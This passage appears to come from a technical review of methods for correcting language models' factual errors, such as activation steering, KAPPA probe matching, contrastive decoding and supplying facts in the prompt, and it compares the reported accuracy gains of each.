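The length of the answer may also matter. In the binding task, steering acts just before a one-word answer. Liu's errors develop over hundreds of words, and a probe that read the activations before the model began to write was barely better than guessing. The Fermi question also has a short answer but, unlike the binding task, depends on facts learned in training.

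Evidence on steering models to use stored facts is limited and mostly discouraging. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on questions about less popular entities. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 points where the models' wrong answers had been inconsistent, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had been confident. In 139 cases, the model's main answer was wrong but at least one of five further samples was right. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these in the three models, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random vector. Because the vector was meant to encourage abstention, we can infer little from these results about how a vector aimed at the right answer would perform.

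*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) steered models towards their stored answers and describes one case in which this failed. The prompt supported the false claim that George V Coast is in Africa. Although its stored answer was Antarctica, the model kept answering "Africa" at every steering strength tested.

### Matching the model's choice to a probe

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, calculate a new correction for every prompt, unlike the single threshold shift that fixed Qwen3-0.6B's yes-or-no answers. Their method, KAPPA, uses two probes on the same activations. The *knowledge probe* predicts the right option, and the *prediction probe* predicts the option the model will choose. KAPPA makes the smallest change to the residual stream that gives the second probe the same scores as the first:

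h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(s_know − s_pred)

The columns of W are the prediction probe's weights for each option, and the two s vectors contain the probes' scores. Suppose the prediction probe gives Einstein 2 and Fermi 1, while the knowledge probe gives Einstein 0 and Fermi 3. KAPPA then changes h just enough to lower Einstein's prediction score by 2 and raise Fermi's by 2. Later layers still have to turn that change into a different answer.

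On a four-option version of TruthfulQA, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3%. Adding a plain difference vector instead raised it to 62.3%. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its knowledge probe scored 80.1%.

Some of these gains may come from what the knowledge probes learned from the labelled questions they were trained on. On a test of social bias, for example, the right answer to about half the questions is "undetermined". Llama chose that option 13% to 27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38% to 51%.

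KAPPA may also help less with factual recall. On five knowledge benchmarks, the knowledge probe's accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below the model's to 3.4 points above it. Those benchmarks don't focus on similar entities, so the gap between probe and model could be larger on TrapQA. But the corrections often failed to transfer from one benchmark to another. On TruthfulQA questions without answer options, KAPPA raised Qwen's accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

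### Amplifying the neglected words

Contrastive decoding works on the model's output probabilities, so it needs neither a probe nor labelled examples. In their 2024 study of overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues removed words from the prompt one at a time to find those that the model was neglecting. They then scored each plausible next token y by how much the neglected word supported it:

score(y) = log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without the word)

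In the made-up Fermi example, suppose that removing the word "not" changed the logits like this:

| | Albert | Enrico |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with "not" | 15 | 14 |
| Logit without "not" | 17 | 13 |
| Difference | −2 | +1 |

Using logits instead of log probabilities shifts both differences by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. "Enrico" now ranks first because the subtraction removes the lead that "Albert" had without the "not". The method can help only if the neglected word moves the scores in the right direction. It can also overturn a correct answer if it amplifies the wrong word.

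The method reduced error rates by 11.2% to 39.4% in relative terms. The largest relative reduction was on questions about when events happened, where the error rate fell from 23.1% to 14.0%, or about 9 percentage points. On questions about celebrities, three models still gave wrong answers 65% to 76% of the time, down from 81% to 86%.

A 2025 version by Zhang and colleagues did better, raising Llama 2 7B's accuracy on overshadowed event times from 41.4% to 65.0%. Asking the model to reason step by step instead lowered accuracy slightly, from 41.4% to 40.4%. These tests used small models from 2023 and included no check questions, so it is unclear how many of the corrected errors involved facts that the models could state.

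### Putting the fact into the text

Giving the model the facts in writing has worked better against conflation itself. On Scientist QA, supplying profiles removed almost all errors, and more thinking removed most errors for two of the four models.

Ravulapalli and colleagues used a probe to decode the binding, then wrote it into the prompt just before the query. Accuracy rose by 20.5 points on average across six models, while inserting a wrong obligation in the same format lowered it by 9.6 points. DeepSeek-Coder, which steering had barely helped, improved from 27.9% to 68.7%.

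That last result is hard to reconcile with their other measurements. In the detection experiment, the probe had the right obligation on only 14% of DeepSeek-Coder's errors. Even if the probe was also right on every prompt the model answered correctly, it could have supplied the right binding on only about 38% of prompts. Either the decoder worked much better here than in the detection experiment, or the inserted text helped in some other way. The researchers did not keep records of individual prompts, so they can't check which.

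The approaches also differ in what they require:

| Approach | Activations | Labelled examples | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards the probe's answer | yes | yes | a layer where steering changes the answer |
| KAPPA | yes | yes | a fixed set of options for training |
| Contrastive decoding | no | no | token probabilities and extra runs |
| Thinking | no | no | more generated text |
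| Facts in the prompt | no | no | a reliable source for the relevant facts |

The model itself could supply the facts. When the check questions flag one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers as wrong, a program could switch it to the other scientist. By the published counts, this would cut the model's total errors at low thinking from 699 to 291, or from 23.9% of questions to 9.9%, without changing its activations. The program would still need a way to choose which fact to ask about.
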